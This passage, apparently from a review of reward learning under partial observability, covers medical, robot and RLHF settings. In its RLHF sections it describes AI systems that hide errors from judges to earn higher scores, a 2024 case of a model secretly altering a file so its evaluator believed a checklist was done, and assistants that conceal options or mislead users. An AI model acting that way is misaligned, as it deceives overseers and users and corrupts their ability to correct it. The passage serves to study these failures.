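| Simulated cancer treatment | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Low blood pressure in intensive care | All recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Low blood pressure in intensive care | Time and weakly predictive variables | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Low blood pressure in intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

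In the navigation tasks, the size varies with the number of hidden facts rather than the number of choices that depend on them. In the medical tasks, it grows as the learner loses useful variables. Adding weakly predictive variables to the intensive-care record hardly changed it, so the measure seems to respond to information that matters for decisions rather than to the amount of data.

The intensive-care data came from 1,684 real stays, with hourly choices between no treatment, fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, or both. Matching about 90% of these choices is less impressive than it sounds, because the algorithm fits up to 120 numbers to each stay and an average stay contains only about 60 choices, although the penalty pushes many of the numbers towards zero. Comparing the rows is more informative. When the learner had all the recorded variables, the adjustments shrank by more than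 half but didn't disappear, so the doctors may have relied on things that nobody recorded.

That conclusion depends on assuming that the doctors chose well. The method would also need adjustments to explain the choices of a doctor who habitually prefers fluids or makes mistakes. It can show how much information would have to be missing, but not whether it was. A hospital could check whether the adjustments vary with the patient or with the doctor on duty. If they vary with the doctor, habit is the more likely explanation. If patients recover unusually well after departures from the usual treatment, the doctors probably knew something that the record left out.

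The most direct test is to record what information the person used. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) describes people who operate robots by remote control to produce training data. An operator may choose which arm to use after seeing something that the robot's cameras miss. A robot trained on such recordings chose the correct arm 50% of the time, no better than chance. When the operators searched for the object through the robot's cameras as part of the demonstration, the trained robot chose correctly every time.

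Sometimes something blocks the learner's own view of part of the behaviour. The simplest method is to use only the parts it saw. Another is expectation-maximization, which alternates between guessing the hidden parts from the current reward and updating the reward from those guesses. Shahryari and Doshi used it for the robot that listens to a patroller. Mai, Low and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data*, solve a set of linear equations for the probability that someone last seen in one place will reach the place where the learner sees them next, which avoids guessing individual routes. They tested this on 1,832 taxi trips through a network of 7,288 road links, after deleting stretches of the routes. All the methods did about equally well when the gaps were small. When the gaps were large, the linear equations did best, and expectation-maximization did worse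 than ignoring the gaps because it considered only short routes across them. Suresh and Doshi's onion-sorting robot, which also sums over the possibilities for what it missed, learned from 12 recordings with about four hidden moments each. Of the onions it threw out, 92% were blemished, compared with 62% for expectation-maximization.

### Asking people, and other tests

People can also say what they are thinking while they act. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they worked out the rules of computer games that came without instructions. Someone who keeps pushing an object might be experimenting, carrying out a solution or acting on a wrong belief, and the actions look the same. The speech let the researchers separate wrong beliefs about the rules from failed plans and from slips in which a player pressed something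 they didn't intend to. They found 15 wrong conclusions about the rules, and the players later corrected 11 of them.

Fifteen is a small number for 144 recordings with more than 136,000 actions, and the players probably held other wrong beliefs that they never mentioned. Speech is also less useful for finding blind spots, since people can't report what they don't know they missed. A cook who says "now the salt" as she picks up the sugar shows that she remembers the recipe, but she may have confused the jars or reached for the wrong one.

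Several causes can also act at once, as in the kitchen experiment, so a test that supports one explanation doesn't rule out the others. The table lists what to look for in each case.

| Explanation | Tell-tale pattern | Test that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited sight | She acts alike in situations that look alike to her, and may go to check | Label the jars or bring her closer, and see whether her behaviour changes |
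| Slips | Her mistakes are scattered over many wrong actions | Offer many options and repeat the choice; the mistakes continue even with a clear view |
| False belief about what actions do | She errs in the same direction whatever her goal, even with a clear view | Give her several known goals, or ask her to predict what an action will do |
| Giving in to temptation | She changes her mind when the tempting option is close | Repeat the outing once she knows all the options, and see whether she sets out for the same place and gives in again |
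| Missing records | She acts differently in situations that look the same in the record, often with good results | Record what she was going by, or ask her |
| Learner's view blocked | There are gaps in the recording where something blocked the camera | Add a second camera |

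## Learning from the judgements of people who see only part

So far, the learner has inferred rewards from people's actions. It can also infer them from people's judgements about which of two things an AI system did was better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, the learner fits a reward function to many of these comparisons and then trains the system to maximize that reward. The person making the comparisons, called the judge below, doesn't have to be able to do the task.

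Judges often see only part of what the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that people who rate ChatGPT's answers don't see the web pages it read. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts a case from 2017 in which judges watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. They sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour.

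A person's limited view can do more harm when a system learns from their judgements than when it learns from their demonstrations. RLHF trains the system to do whatever the judge seems to like, and that can include changing what the judge sees. In contrast, fog that limits a demonstrator's view doesn't change in response to what the learner infers.

### A failure that scores better when hidden

Let G be the return of a run, meaning its total reward. Ordinary RLHF makes the full-view assumption about the judge and applies the softmax rule to the two returns:

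P(prefers run 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [G(run 1) − G(run 2)]))

If this is correct, unlimited comparisons determine the return of every run, apart from a constant added to all of them, and that is enough to find the best policy. Lang and colleagues replace each return with the one the judge expects, given what she saw. If she saw o and gives each possible run the probability B(run | o), she scores it as

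G_B(o) = Σ B(run | o) · G(run)

Suppose an AI system can try to install a program on a woman's computer, and she judges the system by reading a log. The attempt works half the time. A failure does more harm if the system hides the error message, because she then doesn't know the computer needs repair. When the log is empty, she thinks there is a 10% chance the system hid a failure and a 90% chance it didn't try.

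| What happened | True return | What the log shows | Return she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installation worked | 6 | "Installed" | 6 |
| It failed, and the system showed the error | −10 | An error message | −10 |
| It failed, and the system hid the error | −12 | Nothing | 0.1 × (−12) + 0.9 × 0 = −1.2 |
| The system didn't try | 0 | Nothing | −1.2 |

With β = 1, she prefers the hidden failure to the open one more than 99.9% of the time. If she had seen everything, she would have preferred the open failure 88% of the time. The system's policies then compare like this:

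| Policy | True average | Average of her scores |
|---|---|---|
| Don't try | 0 | −1.2 |
| Try, and show errors | −2 | −2 |
| Try, and hide errors | −3 | 2.4 |

Ordinary RLHF treats the judge's scores as the true returns, so it trains the system to hide errors, the worst of the three policies. Lang and colleagues proved that, if the state fully determines what the judge sees, RLHF with unlimited comparisons always selects the policy she scores highest on average.

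A more suspicious judge doesn't solve the problem. If she thinks an empty log means a hidden failure with probability above 5/6, the system no longer gains by hiding errors. But she then also gives a very low score to a system that didn't try. At a probability of 0.9, not trying scores −10.8, so the system learns to try and show its errors, even though not trying would be better.

### Two ways of looking good

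Lang and colleagues name these two failures. They measure how much the judge overestimates a policy's runs on average and, separately, how much she underestimates them, then compare the policy with the truly best one.

Deceptive inflation occurs when the policy gets a higher score from the judge and makes her overestimate more. Hiding errors makes the trusting judge overestimate by an average of 5.4 units, while not trying causes no overestimate.

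Overjustification means that the policy reduces how much the judge underestimates its reward, but earns less true reward. With the suspicious judge, trying openly removes an underestimate of 10.8 but loses 2 units of true reward. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, which keeps the supervisor well informed but leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

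They proved that if RLHF prefers a policy that isn't truly the best, and the best policy doesn't get the top score, at least one of these failures must occur. The argument follows from an identity:

judge's score − true return = overestimate − underestimate

The policy that RLHF prefers has a higher score and a lower true return than the best policy, so its score minus its true return is larger. Its overestimate must therefore be larger than the best policy's, or its underestimate smaller. The theorem again assumes that the state determines what the judge sees. It also applies to direct preference optimization, an alternative that trains the system on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward function.

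The two categories overlap more than their names suggest. Hiding errors from the trusting judge also counts as overjustification, because the system no longer produces runs in which it doesn't try, and she undervalues those runs by 1.2 units. The definition of overjustification doesn't require the system to explain or justify anything.

The problem would disappear if the judge knew the system's policy and reasoned perfectly about it. If she knew that the system always tried the installation and hid any errors, she would conclude from an empty log that it had failed. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

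Language models have shown similar behaviour. Lang and Forré describe a 2024 experiment in which a model changed a file without its simulated evaluator's knowledge, so that the evaluator believed the model had completed a checklist. In another experiment that year, language models misled real people, who lacked the time or expertise to check answers and programs properly and rated the work as better than it was. The problem therefore isn't limited to small worked examples, but models have changed so much since then that these results don't indicate how often current ones mislead their judges.

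### What remains ambiguous when the learner knows the judge's beliefs

The learner could use the judge's actual beliefs instead of assuming she sees everything, much as Choi and Kim's learner does with demonstrations. In the installation example, it would treat −1.2 as an average over two kinds of run. But it would still have to infer the return of each kind, which her choices may not determine.

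Suppose she thinks that when the log shows "Installed", there is a 10% chance that the system had switched error messages off. Her score of 6 fits a return of 6 in both cases, but it also fits a return of 5 with error messages on and 15 with them off, since 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6. She would make the same choices under either reward function. Under the second, hiding errors has an average return of 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × (−12) = 1.5, which is better than not trying. Even a learner with a perfect model of her beliefs could therefore train the system to hide its errors.

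Lang and colleagues proved exactly how much ambiguity remains. Someone could add a function G′ to the true return without changing any of the judge's choices if G′ averages to zero under every belief she might form:

Σ B(run | o) · G′(run) = 0 for every o

G′ must also be a return that some reward function could produce. Sometimes only zero satisfies both conditions, and then her choices determine the return up to a constant. In other cases the ambiguity is so large that a policy that is best under one return function that fits her choices can be arbitrarily bad under the true one.

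Assumptions from the designer can help. Suppose the designer specifies that a working program is worth the same whether or not error messages were on, and that a hidden failure is at least as bad as a visible one. Her scores then imply that not trying has a return of at least −0.22, and that both ways of trying have average returns of no more than −2. These bounds don't determine all the returns, but they are enough to show that the system shouldn't try.

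Lang and colleagues also ran a small experiment on two software installation tasks, each with two settings, using a simulated judge whose beliefs were available to the learner. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. The learner that used the judge's beliefs found it in three of the four cases, but in the fourth it still hid errors because of the remaining ambiguity. One of the three successes was also ambiguous, and the researchers attributed it to luck.

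### Modelling what the judge noticed

Nobody reading a log works out a probability for every possible sequence of events inside a computer. Lang and Forré therefore describe the judge's beliefs in terms of features, such as "this code is valid" or "this code has a security hole". Each feature has a strength and a worth:

judge's score = Σ (strength she believes the feature has) × (its worth to her)

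true return = Σ (strength it actually has) × (its worth to her)

Suppose a woman reviews two pieces of valid code, and both have a security hole. She misses the hole in the first and scores it 5, but notices the hole in the second and scores it −3. A learner that knows what she noticed infers that validity is worth 5 to her and a security hole −8. It can then correct her first score from 5 to −3. But if she had never noticed a security hole, her scores would be consistent with a security hole having any value. Lang and Forré show that the learner might then infer a reward function that favours security holes.

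They proved that the judge's scores determine the true return whenever the actual features of every possible run are a weighted sum of feature lists that she has believed some run to have. The scores can therefore be enough even if she misjudges many runs, as long as she sometimes recognises each kind of problem. The learner has to identify when she recognises one, so it must be better than she is at finding security holes, but it can learn from her scores how bad they are.

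Small errors in the learner's model of her beliefs may be tolerable. Lang and colleagues proved that if no ambiguity remains and the error in the assumed beliefs is small enough, the error in the inferred return is at most proportional to it. But the multiplier can be large. Suppose a security hole is worth −8. If she is sure she has found one, her belief has a strength of 1 and her score drops by 8. A learner that assumes a strength of 0.95 infers a worth of about −8.4. If she only faintly suspects a hole, with a strength of 0.1, her score drops by 0.8. A learner that assumes a strength of 0.05 then infers a worth of −16, although its assumption is again off by only 0.05. The theorem covers beliefs about whole runs, and Lang and Forré leave a version for features to future work.

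They offer another way to manage without the exact belief model. The learner can use a more flexible model that "covers" the correct one, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of true returns and judge's scores that the correct model allows. They proved that if a covering model leaves no ambiguity, any reward function that fits the judge's scores under that model gives the correct returns. However, a more flexible model can leave more ambiguity. In one of their examples, the judge watches a hand and a button on a small grid from below and doesn't care which way round the scene is. A model that treats mirror images as different situations covers her beliefs, but it removes the ambiguity only if the designer adds the assumption that mirror images have equal rewards.

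Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from a large AI model's internal representations. In the simplest version, the reward model learns to predict the judge's scores from only what she saw, then scores complete records. In the installation example, it would learn from the logs that errors are bad, and could then recognise an error the system had hidden from her. They haven't tested this. This version also wouldn't be enough if she saw the evidence but didn't understand it, because the reward model would have to reproduce her misunderstanding during training. For that case, they suggest prompting the model to think like a human evaluator or using an earlier, less capable version, which they call the most speculative part of their proposal.

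### When the judge is wrong about what happens next

Judges usually compare short clips, so their choices may depend on how they think each clip would continue. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) studies judges who see everything in the clip but have false expectations about what comes after it.

Suppose a robot stands on the second of six squares in a row, with treasure on the sixth. The treasure is worth 10 units and each step subtracts 1. In clip A the robot moves one square left, and in clip B it moves two squares right. One judge knows the left end is a dead end. Another thinks the row wraps around, so a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right.

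| How the judge scores a clip | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only the rewards in the clip | −1 | −2 |
| Adds the expected future, knows about the dead end | −1 + 5 = 4 | −2 + 8 = 6 |
| Adds the expected future, thinks the row wraps around | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 8 = 6 |

The usual RLHF model is the first row, in which both judges should prefer clip A. Another approach scores each step by its advantage, meaning how much worse it is than the best step available. If the learner knows that the row doesn't wrap around and assumes that the judge knows it too, the second judge's choices suggest that she wants the robot to be at the left end. Marklund and Van Roy instead use the score in the last two rows:

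score = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T)

Here r is the reward function, s_T is the state at the end of the clip, and V is the future reward that the judge expects from there. The learner estimates r and V together, without assuming that V is correct. It can separate them because r counts at every step and V counts only at the end. If the judge prefers clips that end on the left-hand square, but not clips that only pass through it, her preference must come from the reward she expects after the clip ends. When two clips end in the same state, V cancels out and only r affects her choice.

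Their theorem rests on two axioms:

- Some reward function represents the judge's preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of probabilities over endless futures.
- She imagines some policy and some rule for how the world changes, and prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the lottery that would follow it under them. In the imagined world, the starting point has no effect on how often each state occurs in the long run.

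If both axioms hold, some pair of r and V reproduces all her preferences between clips. In every such pair, r also represents her preferences between lotteries, even if she imagines the world incorrectly. Her expectations can shift r only by a constant, because the second axiom makes the long-run average reward the same from every starting point.

In the ice cream example, the learner couldn't separate the person's beliefs from her values because her choices depended only on the product of the two. A clip of the robot also shows outcomes, so a person judging it can respond to what happened as well as to what she expects. But this helps only if she can tell from the clip whether the robot is achieving what she wants.

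Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a five-by-five grid with two simulated judges who had the same goal, one of whom thought the grid wrapped around. The learner recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 squares. Comparing clips that ended on the same square made learning faster.

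These judges scored clips exactly as the learner assumed. If a judge uses advantages and has false beliefs about the world, this learner also infers the wrong reward function, so the method depends on how people really judge clips. It also wouldn't help with the empty log, where the judge is wrong about what has already happened.

### When the learner has to reconstruct the state

Sometimes neither the judge nor the learner sees the state. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, consider a learner that has a record of observations and actions. It estimates a POMDP from data, uses the Bayes filter to reconstruct beliefs along each run, and fits a reward function to people's comparisons of the runs. Any error in the estimated POMDP causes errors in the beliefs, which distort the learned reward.

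They proved an upper limit on the error in the reward, which has roughly this form:

C₁ · √(d/N) + C₂ · ε/√ζ + C₃ · √ζ

Here d is the number of reward features, N is the number of comparisons, and ε is an upper limit on the average error in the beliefs. The constant ζ (zeta) keeps the calculation stable when the comparisons contain little information about some features. More comparisons shrink only the first term. Zolnouri and Cayci choose ζ roughly in proportion to ε, so the other two terms shrink roughly in proportion to the square root of ε. Reducing those terms tenfold would therefore require cutting the error limit ε by a factor of about 100.

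The theorem requires errors in the beliefs to fade instead of building up:

(1 − κ_P) · (4 − 3κ_O) < 1

κ_P measures how much the possible next states overlap when someone takes the same action in two different states, and κ_O measures the same overlap for observations. Both are worst-case values between 0 and 1. If two states never produce the same observation, κ_O is 0 and the condition requires κ_P to be above 0.75, which means the influence of past states must fade very quickly. On a computer, if the system waits, an installed program stays installed and a missing one stays missing, so κ_P is 0 and the condition fails. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition can be too strict when events are nearly predictable.

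They also assume that the judge's choices follow from correct beliefs given the record. In their analysis, only the learner has false beliefs, so the theorem doesn't cover a judge who trusts an empty log too much. Their experiments used synthetic data and were consistent with the theorem.

### Why a helpful assistant might block someone's view

In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant both act, whereas in RLHF the person only judges. They share one reward function, which only the person knows at the start. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which the person and the assistant may each see only part of the situation.

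An ideal assistant in such a game can have a reason to reveal errors. In one of their examples, the assistant installs a program that works half the time, and can switch on a log. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 unit if the program works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without the log, she would lose half a unit on average by running it, so she doesn't and gets nothing. With the log, she runs it only when the program works, and gains half a unit on average. The best assistant therefore switches the log on, because its reward depends on what actually happens rather than, as in RLHF, on what the judge thinks happened.

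But even an assistant that has exactly the same goals as the person may sometimes block her view. Emmons and colleagues count an action as interference if it gives her less information than another action with the same effects on the world and the immediate reward. Suppose she has to choose one of ten available versions of a program. Only two work with her other software, and only the assistant knows which. She chooses correctly one time in five if she sees the whole list, and every time if the assistant hides the eight that don't work.

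Emmons and colleagues proved that in some games like this one, the assistant interferes in every optimal pair of policies. They also proved that the assistant never needs to interfere if it knows nothing that the person doesn't, or if it can send her unlimited messages without penalty. Real messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them, so the researchers still expect the problem to matter in practice.

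Hiding the eight versions reduces her information only if she doesn't know the assistant's policy. If she does know it, she learns more from the short list than from the full one, because the short list shows her which versions work. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference, if interference is defined for whole policies instead of single actions. They prefer "interference" to "deception" because a person who knows the policy can still form accurate beliefs. A person who doesn't know it could easily conclude that the other eight versions don't exist.

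An assistant may also interfere with what a person sees to find out what she wants. Suppose a woman must choose between two computers from different manufacturers, both built around ordinary processors (CPUs). She cares a little about the manufacturer and a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics processors (GPUs) instead. The assistant will later have to choose between a CPU machine and a GPU machine for her. If it shows her the truth, it learns only which manufacturer she prefers. If it makes one of the computers look like a GPU machine, it learns which type she prefers. This reveals her taste, as the large sign at the bread stall did, but it deceives her.

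Emmons and colleagues proved that in this game, the best result requires either interference or a person who is willing to signal by picking the computer she likes less. Neither is needed if the person and the assistant can communicate with each other. The assistant could ask her, but Emmons and colleagues argue that this would become a burden if the assistant had many decisions to make.

The person's own mistakes can provide another reason. In their example, one of two command settings is better than the other, by either 1 unit or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show a long manual that says which setting is better and by how much, or a summary that says only which is better. The person follows the softmax rule with β = 1:

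| What she reads | Difference she expects | Chance that she chooses correctly | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 | 0.982 | 4 × 0.982 = 3.93 |
| Manual | 1 or 7 | 0.731 or 0.999 | 0.5 × (1 × 0.731 + 7 × 0.999) = 3.86 |

She does slightly better with the summary. Emmons and colleagues proved that for every value of β there is a game in which the best assistant interferes for this kind of reason. They explain the example by saying people are more likely to misread a long manual, but the calculation doesn't involve length. The manual does worse because softmax choosers make more mistakes when they know that little is at stake. The result is therefore only as reliable as the softmax rule, which only roughly describes how people make mistakes.

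Their experiment simulates a shopper choosing among products. Each product's value is the sum of two parts. The shopper sees one part, and the assistant sees the other for some products. The assistant can hide products it knows are poor, but then the shopper can't use what she knows about them. The more the assistant knew that the shopper didn't, the stronger its incentive to hide products. The simulated shopper takes the display at face value, but a real one might stop trusting the assistant if she discovered that it hides products.
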